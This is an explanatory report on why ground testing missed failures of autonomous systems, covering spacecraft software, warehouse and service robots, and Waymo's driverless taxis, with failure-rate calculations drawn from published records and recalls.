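Nicola Muscettola, a computer scientist on the project, said in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) that the team had run the program "about 3,000 times on Earth" and never seen the bug. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean runs put the failure rate below about 0.1 per cent per run, with 95 per cent confidence. The same limit applies to the flight if it was just another such run. A second calculation needs no confidence level. If 3,001 runs are interchangeable and exactly one fails, the chance that it is the last one is 1 in 3,001.

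The list of tests in Bernard and colleagues' report suggests that the deadlock appeared in flight because the flight differed from the ground runs, rather than because the team was very unlucky.

| Where the tests ran | What they included | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Workstations | Planner only | 1,614 |
| Low-fidelity benches | Remote Agent with the team's own simulators | 1,800 or more |
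| Medium-fidelity bench | Flight processor and flight software, with simulated hardware | 10 |
| Two high-fidelity benches | Flight computer, flight software and some spare flight hardware | 22 |

These add up to slightly more than 3,400 runs, which is probably where Muscettola's round figure came from. Almost half of them tested the planner alone and could not have triggered a deadlock between two tasks in the executive. Most of the rest used simulators that imitated only the messages from the flight software and the delays before they arrived. Such simulators can check whether Remote Agent sends the right command, but they are much less useful for checking when the scheduler switches tasks, because that depends on everything else the processor is doing. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, give this dependence as the reason the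 deadlock happened in space after thousands of clean runs on the ground.

Only 32 of the listed runs combined the flight processor with the actual flight software. Thirty-two runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 9 per cent.

Runs also varied in length, so hours may be a better measure of exposure. Havelund and colleagues put system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed at more than 300 hours. By the rule of three, 300 clean hours allow a failure rate of up to 1 per cent per hour. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the roughly 20 hours before the team noticed the deadlock is

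1 − e^(−0.01 × 20) ≈ 0.18

or 18 per cent. The realistic tests were therefore quite compatible with a deadlock on the first day, even if conditions on the testbed had matched those in space exactly. Too little exposure and unrealistic timing may both have played a part, and a single failure cannot show which mattered more.

### Searching every ordering

Each test run covers only the order of events that the scheduler happens to produce. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways, and repeated runs may produce the same few.

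In model checking, an engineer writes a simplified model of the program and a property that should always hold, such as "no task ends while it still holds a lock". The checker starts from the model's initial state and follows every possible step from each state it reaches, without exploring the same state twice. If it reaches a state that breaks the property, it outputs the sequence of steps that led there.

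In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center applied the model checker SPIN to part of the executive. Havelund and colleagues spent about 12 person-weeks reducing some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. The searches typically took between half a second and 20 seconds, covered up to 200,000 states, and revealed five errors. Four were classic concurrency errors, which arise when tasks interleave in unexpected ways, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The executive's developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them.

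One of the five faults was in a task that watched for unexpected changes in the spacecraft's state. The task checked for new events and then went to sleep, so it could miss an event that arrived in between. The researchers recommended a critical section to prevent this. The fault that stopped Remote Agent in flight had exactly the same pattern, but it was in a part of the executive written after the 1997 check had ended. The researchers were evaluating model checking and had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify all of Remote Agent.

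After the deadlock, the same group tried to find the fault independently. They received the executive's source code on the Friday of the second run and gave themselves the weekend. Some read the code and picked out about 700 lines that looked suspicious. The others, without knowing why, wrote a small model of those lines and searched it. By Sunday morning they had found the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

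The exercise was not completely blind, since the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive. Members of both teams also recognised the pattern from 1997. This helps explain how they found the fault so quickly, and suggests that a reviewer who knew the 1997 result might have spotted it before launch just by reading the new code.

Model checking also has limits. To keep the search small, the researchers modelled only a few tasks and left out most details, mostly without proving that their simplifications preserved every error. A search that found no errors would therefore not have shown that the executive was free of deadlocks. A model of the executive alone would also not have included the message that went missing in the second run.

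### Autonomous Sciencecraft on EO-1

Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 for about 35 hours in total. A later NASA system with a similar structure, the Autonomous Sciencecraft, ran for years on Earth Observing One (EO-1), a satellite launched in November 2000. The software analysed images on board for signs of eruptions, floods or melting ice. A planner could then schedule further images, and an executive checked and sent the commands. According to JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, the software operated EO-1 from 2004 to 2017, took over 67,000 images and issued about three million commands. It controlled everything except manoeuvres and orbit burns.

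The team extended the software's control in steps. *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2005) lists them by date.

| Date | What the team tried on the satellite |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | Software for detecting clouds in images |
| May 2003 | The executive, including commands to calibrate an instrument |
| July 2003 | Plans that the planner had made on the ground |
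| January–February 2004 | Taking images with the planner running on board |
| April 2004 | Choosing new observations from the software's own analysis of images |

The team tested in orbit partly because the ground testbeds were poor, as Sherwood, Chien and colleagues (2006) explain in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*. They limited the risk by running the software on the data recorder's processor instead of the satellite's main one. Operators could also shut the software down from the ground, and the satellite's original fault protection could reject dangerous commands. By 2006 the Autonomous Sciencecraft had become EO-1's main planning and control system.

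The most common failures came from errors in the software's models of the satellite, according to *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005). On 15 July 2004, for example, the executive did not start a scheduled transmission of images because a rule required the radio's voltage and current to be within a set range first. Those readings were meaningless until the radio was on. The testbed had no radio, and its simulator always supplied the readings of one that was already on, so the mistaken rule had passed the tests. Operators sent the images down manually.

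The testbed also understated processor load. In November 2003 the satellite's data recorder switched off near the end of an image. On the ground the processor had been only 80 per cent busy at that point, but *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, by Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, reports that it reached 100 per cent in flight. The full load delayed a routine that checks memory for errors, and after eight seconds a protective response cut the recorder's power. The available documentation did not mention that response, and engineers discovered it only by reading the code.

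In January 2005, after about a year of successful operation and 800 images, the planner crashed while the satellite was apparently idle. Engineers could not reproduce the crash on the ground. They eventually found that a new feature in the latest software release was writing summaries of science data into the planner's memory. The software that had run successfully for the previous year did not have this feature. The team had also stopped testing each release exhaustively, because this took months and found little, and instead tested mainly what had changed. Such tests can easily miss new code that damages old code, although exhaustive ground tests might have missed this fault too.

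Later that month, operators switched the radio on by hand for an unscheduled contact. The planner's model allowed the radio to be turned on only from the "off" state, so the planner deleted the next scheduled contact. In two other cases, the executive recorded a successful action as a failure. One error left an image unprocessed, and the other led only to a second command to close an instrument cover that was already closed.

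In five of these six cases, a check or protective response reacted to something that posed no danger. The many layers of checks probably made the satellite safer, but they also interrupted its work. All six cases date from before March 2005, and the engineers chose which ones to describe. JPL's totals for 2004 to 2017 include no count of failures, so a failure rate cannot be calculated for the 67,000 images.

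## Warehouse and service robots

Warehouse robots do far more work in a year than any spacecraft, but their operators publish throughput more often than fault logs. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, relies on company reports for the largest fleets. Amazon reports that it operates more than a million robots, and Figure AI reports that its humanoid robots worked ten-hour shifts at BMW and contributed to more than 30,000 vehicles. These figures are not enough to calculate a failure rate. *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026), a public data set, is a rare exception. It records the outcome of each operation, the number of retries and the reason the operation ended.

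Two of the more detailed warehouse records are Amazon's papers on a robot that picks packages and a fire service's reports on a warehouse that burned down. Service robots, which work among people in places like offices and care homes, have much smaller fleets but better records, because researchers ran several of them and published the results.

### Amazon's package-picking robot

Robin is a robot arm that uses suction cups to lift packages from a pile on a conveyor belt and place them one at a time on mobile robots, which carry them away for sorting. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Robin fleet handled up to five million packages a day and more than 200 million during the evaluation. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023), a later abstract from the same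 group, reports a total of more than two billion.

Robin fails mainly by finding no package it can reach without a collision, dropping a package, or lifting two at once. To reduce dropped packages, the engineers trained a model on about 395,000 past picks to estimate the chance that a pick would succeed. The model uses features such as the package's height, the flatness of its surface and the number of suction cups touching it. The robot first tries the pick with the highest estimated chance of success.

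The engineers first scored the model offline, on past picks that were not in its training data. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen successful pick above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They then compared ranking methods on working robots, with about 1.16 million picks per method.

| Where the robot could grip a package | Best offline score | Live success, hand-written rules | Live success, learned ranking |
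|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 0.76 | 92.3% | 93.7% |
| Anywhere, with a preference for the centre | 0.85 | 90.6% | 93.1% |

As the offline test suggested, the model helped, and the gain was larger where the score was higher. But the setting with the higher score also had more failures in production. The score measures how well a model separates good picks from bad ones, not how many good picks are available. An offline test also uses picks the robot has already made, so it doesn't capture how a working robot changes the pile with every package it removes.

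Production figures also vary. Li and colleagues report a 98 per cent success rate over all 200 million packages, well above any result in the table, and do not explain the difference. At five million picks a day, a 98 per cent success rate means 100,000 daily failures, while 93.7 per cent means more than 300,000.

Li and colleagues traced a sizeable share of the model's mistakes to hardware problems such as worn or faulty suction cups. The model had no information about the cups' condition, so it gave the same estimate for a worn cup as for a new one. The test data included worn cups, but nobody was measuring the wear. The engineers planned to use the model to monitor the robots' health, which makes sense because a robot that fails much more often than predicted probably has a hardware problem.

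They also concluded that training on more recent data improved the model, but the evidence is mixed. One newer model beat the older one on both test sets, but its training data included off-centre picks, which the older data lacked. Another newer model, trained only on picks near the centre like the older one, beat it on just one of the two test sets. The older training set was also much smaller, with 230,000 picks.

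A later trial shows that reducing one kind of failure can increase another. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, used a second model to adjust where the suction cups touched the package. Over two million picks in test workcells, the rate of missed picks fell from 2.23 to 1.80 per cent, but the rate of picks that lifted several packages rose from 0.84 to 0.89 per cent. The model that evaluated the picks was trained only on missed ones, and the engineers suspect that a better grip also made it easier to lift a neighbouring package.

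Some failures cause trouble only later. *Stow* (2025) describes an Amazon robot that packs items into fabric shelving. People classified the outcomes of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse. They noted items left hanging out of a bin, which could cause problems once the shelves moved. A count of successful insertions could easily miss these cases.

### Fires at two Ocado warehouses

Ocado, a British online grocer, ran a warehouse in Andover where robots travelled on top of a grid and lifted groceries from below it. On 5 February 2019 a fire started there, burned for four days and destroyed the building. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs the first hour from video.

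| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:41 | An electric arc starts a fire while a robot is charging |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire, which the automatic detection system has missed |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers come on |
| Soon afterwards | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes, and the fire grows significantly |
| About 02:45 | Staff turn the sprinklers back on and call the fire service |

An electrical arc set fire to a robot's plastic lid at Ocado's Andover warehouse, according to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. Ocado said the fault was in a first-generation charger that it used only at Andover, according to Logistics Manager's *Ocado fire caused by battery charger fault*. The fire service's reports contain nothing about how Ocado had tested the charger, but a test could miss such a fault if it ran too few charges. Suppose 500 robots each charge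 ten times a day, and one charge in two million starts a fire. A laboratory that ran 100,000 charges would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no fire, while the warehouse could expect one about every 13 months.

The fire protection failed for a different reason. The insurers had designed the sprinklers to hold a fire in check until firefighters arrived, which assumed that someone would call the fire service promptly, that the sprinklers would stay on and that firefighters could reach the flames. At Andover, the call came an hour late, the sprinklers were interrupted, and the fire was deep inside a grid about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high that had no aisles for people. In a follow-up report, the fire service concluded that, given the delay and the interruption, firefighters could not have saved the building.

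Dense automated storage makes sprinklers less effective. The International Code Council, which writes model building codes, warns that closely packed goods keep water from reaching the fire, that open-topped containers collect the water, and that plastic containers add fuel. Separate tests of sprinklers and robots could miss these effects.

After a robot battery charger caused a fire at its Andover warehouse, Ocado removed the plastic lids and added local smoke detectors, according to InternetRetailing's *Ocado reveals robot battery charger caused Andover warehouse fire*. On 16 July 2021, three robots collided at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, and started another fire. Bateman (2021) reported in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* that the fire brigade sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters. The fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid,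 and the site was operating again two days later.

In *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), Ocado Group credited fire protection measures with helping to contain the fire. It had introduced many of them after a safety review in 2019. The company did not explain why the robots had collided. Replacing the old chargers could not have prevented this fire, but containment measures can work whatever the cause. Ocado changed the robots at Erith afterwards, according to Davey (2021).

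### How long service robots run between failures

Early field robots failed every 6 to 20 hours on average, depending on what counted as a failure, according to *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004), a review of 13 studies of ground robots for military work and urban search and rescue. The most common sources of physical failures were control systems and effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, such as motors, wheels, tracks and grippers. Designers had built and tested many of the robots' bodies and effectors for only a narrow range of conditions. A related paper, *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005), covers 15 models, including robots that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center.

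Later robots in calmer surroundings ran for longer. In the STRANDS project, European universities put mobile robots in a security company's offices in England and a care home in Vienna. The robots checked fire doors, guided visitors, displayed information and recharged themselves. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) counted a run as over when the robot had a failure it could not recover from or needed expert help it had not requested.

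Four robots called CoBots escorted visitors and carried objects between offices at Carnegie Mellon University. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports how often an operator had to correct a CoBot's estimate of its location.

| Robots | Exposure | Event counted | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRANDS, 2014 | 42 days, 49 km | End of a run | 28 hours |
| STRANDS, 2015 | 62 days, 68 km | End of a run | 8.9 days |
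| CoBots, 2011–2014 | 1,280 hours, 1,006 km | Correction of location | 5.8 hours, or 4.5 km |

These intervals cannot be used to rank the robots because the hours were counted differently. STRANDS hours include time spent charging or waiting, and in 2015 the robots performed tasks for only about half of the hours in which the team allowed them to work. The CoBots' hours cover only their deployments, which averaged 24 minutes each.

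The longest STRANDS run lasted 28 days, while a recent public trial of six humanoid robots in a Shanghai convenience store lasted 24 hours. The robots completed 1,730 tasks, and two of the robots failed their assessments, according to *Even Robots Can Get Fired* (Tech Times UK, 2026). Even if all six worked throughout, they accumulated only 144 robot-hours, about a fifth of the length of that STRANDS run.

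The STRANDS team tested its software on recorded data and in simulation. Its first robots, in 2014, still ran for no more than seven days, short of the 15-day target, mostly because programs crashed or deadlocked. By 2015 the team had made the software more robust. Of that year's seven runs, two ended because of bugs in the team's own software, four because of faults in other hardware or software, and one because a decorator switched the robot off. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands. A test of a few days could easily have been too short to reveal this failure.

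### Recovery routines that fail

The seven interrupted runs were only a small part of the problems in 2015. When a robot got stuck, it tried a series of recovery routines, such as waiting, reversing along its path or asking someone for help. Hawes and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if no other failure followed within one minute or one metre of travel.

| Problem | Response | Attempts | Successful |
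|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | Ask a person to push the robot clear | 325 | 54% |
| No route found | Wait, reverse or ask for help | 1,700 | 42% |
| Stuck on carpet | Send stronger commands to the motors | 263 | 6% |

The robots made 2,288 recovery attempts, or about one for every 30 metres travelled. One blockage could lead to several attempts, so the number of separate problems was smaller. Still, counting interrupted runs gives one failure every nine days, while counting recovery attempts gives one every 39 minutes.

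A recovery routine runs only after something else has gone wrong, so it usually gets less testing than the normal behaviour it protects. The routine for freeing a robot stuck on carpet failed more than nine times in ten, presumably because running the wheels faster often could not free it. The test conditions were probably at fault here, and longer tests on a smooth floor would not have exposed the problem.

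### Changing rooms and the people in them

The CoBots' maps showed permanent features such as walls but left out furniture, which people move. On some floors, chairs and tables hid so much of the walls that the robots often got lost. In 2014 the researchers introduced a method that used furniture as temporary landmarks, and on one of these floors the average distance between corrections rose from 0.62 to 4.42 km. Tests in corridors with clearly visible walls would not have shown the need for this method.

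More than 80 per cent of the corrections to the CoBots came in the first half-kilometre of a deployment, largely because an operator had given the robot the wrong starting location. The failure rate therefore reflects the performance of robot and operator together, and better software alone would not have prevented every correction.

Simulation can find many of the difficult places in a building. *RoboVAST* (2026) reports more than 60,000 simulated navigation runs, in which the robot failed most often at corners, in doorways and near walls. The STRANDS robots also had much of their trouble near doors and desks. About two-thirds of the simulated failures came from set-ups in which the robot sometimes succeeded, so running each set-up once would have missed many of these failures.

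It is harder to simulate how people will react to a robot over months. One person, bothered by a CoBot's noise, blocked its corridor with cardboard boxes. The robot stopped and emailed its developers, who later made the robots pass that person's office more slowly to reduce the noise. The robot was probably reaching its destination every day, which is what a navigation test checks. The noise became a problem only because the robot was deployed and someone had to listen to it.

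A short supervised trial can also overestimate how well a robot works alone. The CoBots had no arms, so they needed people to help them use the lifts. When nobody helped for more than five minutes, a robot could send an email. Testers standing nearby will probably respond to requests for help faster than busy office workers.

### Google's waste-sorting robots

Google's waste-sorting robots allow an unusually direct comparison between test and field conditions. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes how the robots were trained to move misplaced rubbish into the correct recycling, compost or landfill bin. They learned by trial and error, first in simulation and then in "robot classrooms", where 20 robots practised at 20 waste stations. Twenty-three robots then made 3,803 visits to 30 stations in three office buildings.

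The researchers first set up the same kind of scene in a classroom and in each office building. The robots succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time in the classroom and 93 per cent in the offices, so moving to a new building made almost no difference.

The robots then sorted whatever office workers had thrown away. The results are reductions in the weight of misplaced waste, so they are not directly comparable with the success rates above. During two periods when the pandemic kept most people at home, the reductions were 52 and 53 per cent. Once the offices were busier, the reduction fell to 39 per cent. The earlier figures come from only 66 station visits and the later one from 277, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

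The most likely explanation is a change in the operational profile. Busy offices produced overflowing bins, tightly packed rubbish and objects too large for the robots to grip. The classroom test had predicted performance very well on its own scenes, but people in the offices were creating different ones. The researchers regularly rebuilt the most common office scenes in the classrooms so the robots could practise on them. This helps with frequent problems, but many scenes were likely to occur only once. Herzog and colleagues do not give a time between failures.

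### Wear and congestion

Wear changes a robot and its surroundings. Robin's suction cups deteriorated, and the CoBots followed the same paths so precisely that they wore tracks into the carpets. A test with new parts on a new floor does not include this wear. Engineers can test with worn parts, but they first need to know which parts wear out and how. Learning this usually takes long operation or accelerated ageing tests.

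Congestion depends on the number of robots. Suppose robots arrive at random at a junction that only one can cross at a time, and that crossing takes five seconds on average. In the simplest queueing model, where crossing times also vary randomly, the average time to get through, including the wait, is

5 / (1 − *u*) seconds

where *u* is the share of time the junction is busy. At 50 per cent use, a robot needs 10 seconds, and at 95 per cent it needs 100. Slightly less than twice the traffic makes the delay ten times as long. In a real warehouse, waiting robots can also block other junctions, which the formula ignores. A trial with a few robots may therefore show almost no delay, because its conditions differ from those of the full fleet.

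*DeepFleet* (2025) describes models trained on operating data to predict how robots move through Amazon's warehouses, partly to forecast congestion. Simulations can also include hundreds of robots, but their results depend on their assumptions. *CARVS* (2026), which plans routes through narrow aisles shared with human pickers, assumes that robots and people do not collide, because the robots reliably detect people and workers can step around the robots. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary operation, but a simulation based on it cannot show what happens when detection fails.

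Robots in a fleet also share computers and networks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 30 faults on 22 of 96 robots during 9,834 task attempts, about one per 330 attempts. Nineteen faults, affecting 18 robots, began with a computing or network problem, such as a computer running out of memory. Nine were hardware faults, which affected six robots. Testing each robot alone would reveal some of these problems but miss those caused by many robots using the same network.

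A robot fleet can also affect the people who work alongside it. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports a study that found 77 per cent more non-severe injuries at robotic warehouses, but fewer severe ones. The warehouses may have differed in other ways, so the robots were not necessarily the cause. But if robots change the pace or kind of work people do, testing the robots alone will not reveal the resulting injuries.

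## Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Unlike most operators of warehouse robots, it publishes how far its fleet has driven, so readers can calculate failure rates. US law also requires it to file a public report on every safety recall. These reports give the date, cause and number of cars affected for several faults that its tests missed.

### How Waymo tests its cars

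Waymo tests on closed courses, in simulation and on public roads with a trained operator behind the wheel. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company combines simulation with real driving because it considers neither sufficient on its own. For example, when an operator takes over from the software, engineers want to know whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

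*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo estimates whether a car would have crashed if the human driver had not taken over. Waymo starts a simulation from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover and runs the same version of the software on the recorded sensor data. It then checks whether the simulated car overlaps with anyone else on the road. If a vehicle behind seems to hit the car, Waymo also simulates how that vehicle's driver would have reacted, so the estimated number of crashes depends partly on a model of human behaviour.

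Waymo also runs a fixed set of more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Engineers chose them mainly from Waymo's driving data and a systematic search for relevant situations. They compared the software's simulated collisions with those of a model driver. One new release braked earlier and had more simulated collisions than its predecessor. It still met the acceptance criteria, and the engineers saw no need for further tests.

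Fatal crashes are too rare to study this way. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues instead reconstructed fatal crashes from the part of Arizona where Waymo operated. They replayed 72 of them with a simulated Waymo car in place of one of the vehicles. When it replaced the vehicle that had started the crash, no crash happened. When it replaced the other vehicle, they estimated that it prevented 82 per cent of the crashes. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports that the software avoided or reduced the severity of every crash except those in which another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind.

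This is good evidence that the software avoids many human mistakes. If a driver caused a crash by running a red light, software that stops at red lights will prevent it almost by definition. But a collection of human crashes contains no examples of mistakes that only software makes. The tests also measure safety by counting collisions, and some of the faults that led to Waymo's recalls, such as passing stopped school buses, caused none.

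### The safety record and the human benchmark

Waymo's cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. According to the company's own analysis, reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), they were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The 82 per cent figure matches the one from the reconstructed crashes only by coincidence.

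Analysts calculate the human benchmark crash rate by dividing the crashes in police reports by the estimated miles that people drove in the same areas. They try to match the kinds of road and the parts of each city in which Waymo operates. They also have to allow for human crashes that nobody reports to the police. If police never hear of a third of human injury crashes, for example, correcting for this raises the human rate by half, which would turn a 73 per cent reduction into an 82 per cent one.

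The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction is

1 − 1.28/4.06 ≈ 0.68

or 68 per cent. The two analyses cover different mileages, so the gap between 68 and 82 per cent does not mean that either is wrong.

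The IIHS result varied widely by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. A fleet-wide average therefore depends on where the cars drive, and could change as Waymo expands even if the software stays the same.

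Critics accept that the numbers look good but question how reliable they are. Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo constantly changes its vehicles and software, so many of the miles come from a system that no longer exists. He also noted that remote staff help the cars, so the record reflects the performance of people and software together.

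None of this seems likely to eliminate a difference as large as both analyses found. The mileage is large enough to give a good estimate of the rate of injury crashes, but not of deaths, which occur only about once in 80 million miles of ordinary American driving. Crash rates also leave out dangerous or disruptive behaviour that does not end in a crash.

### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on while its stop arm was still extended. This was the first known case of a fault that Waymo reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

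The software already had features to stop a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and the older features then made the car move on. The fault came from the combination of old and new code, much like the fault that crashed the planner on the EO-1 satellite in 2005.

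Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The faulty release was in wide use for about eight weeks, or some 16 million miles, and led to 12 known citations, one per 1.3 million miles. At this rate, a 100,000-mile road test of the release would have had only about a 7 per cent chance of producing a citation.

Violations were probably more common than citations, since a violation is cited only if somebody sees or films it. Finding the fault in simulation would still have taken much less effort. The test would have needed a stopped school bus and a check that the car stayed where it was. A check for collisions alone would have passed the faulty software, because no collisions occurred.

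Waymo first noticed the problem by monitoring cars in service. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing school buses and found the cause. They changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way, and installed the update across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

Most of the school-bus incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the repair, so in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether it had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

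At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The National Transportation Safety Board gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

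Changing the software's priorities could not have prevented that mistake. The mistake also shows why testing the driving software alone is incomplete when the car's next move can depend on a person several states away.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes it also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for the reply.

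This worked for several hours. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. and replies slowed. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5.55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that in more than 96 per cent of them the car eventually drove on by itself.

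The disruption was still serious. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The authority's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops rather than cars.

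Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). On the day of the power cut, its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, so a test of one car at one dark light would probably have gone well. Problems arose when many cars needed the same remote staff.

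A queue can build abruptly once cars send requests faster than staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If a blackout produces 15 a minute, they keep up, but if it produces 25, the queue grows by five a minute and reaches 150 cars after half an hour. A car that joins then will wait seven and a half minutes. With a tenth as many cars and the same staff, hardly anyone would wait. Warehouse robots have a similar problem at busy junctions, and a trial with a few robots also fails to reveal it.

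Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, which can make the queue worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests from its cars about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information so they send fewer requests. But Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders cannot estimate how large a blackout the system could now handle.

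### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, after years of autonomous freeway driving. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognise and respond to closures better. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered active construction.

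According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so part of the fault may have been present for years without causing problems. Waymo's cars presumably met more closures as the company expanded its freeway service, and closures vary so much in their signs, cones and lane layouts that a test set can easily omit the ones that cause trouble.

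Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and Sataua dates the gradual return of passenger rides to late July.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November. In another incident, a car drove onto the shoulder to get round police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. It reported no collisions or injuries from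 the closed-lane events.

The June repair may have reduced the number of incursions, but nobody outside Waymo can tell without a count of the closures the cars encountered before and after it. The later events show that fixing the cases already seen was not enough to handle the variety of situations on real freeways.

Waymo issued a second recall that month, this one for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. It followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer directing traffic before something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A test with an officer in plain view throughout would miss this fault. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

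### The same fault in every car

In its recall filings on school buses and on freeway construction zones, Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect, because all of them ran the affected software. A manufacturing defect, by contrast, often affects only some of the vehicles in a recall.

| Fault | Cars recalled | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses (2025) | 3,067 | Software update; regulator examining later violations |
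| Entering freeway construction zones (mid-2026) | 3,871 | Software update; similar events in the autumn |
| Entering closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a repair |
| Not staying stopped for police signals (November 2026) | 4,488 | Software update |

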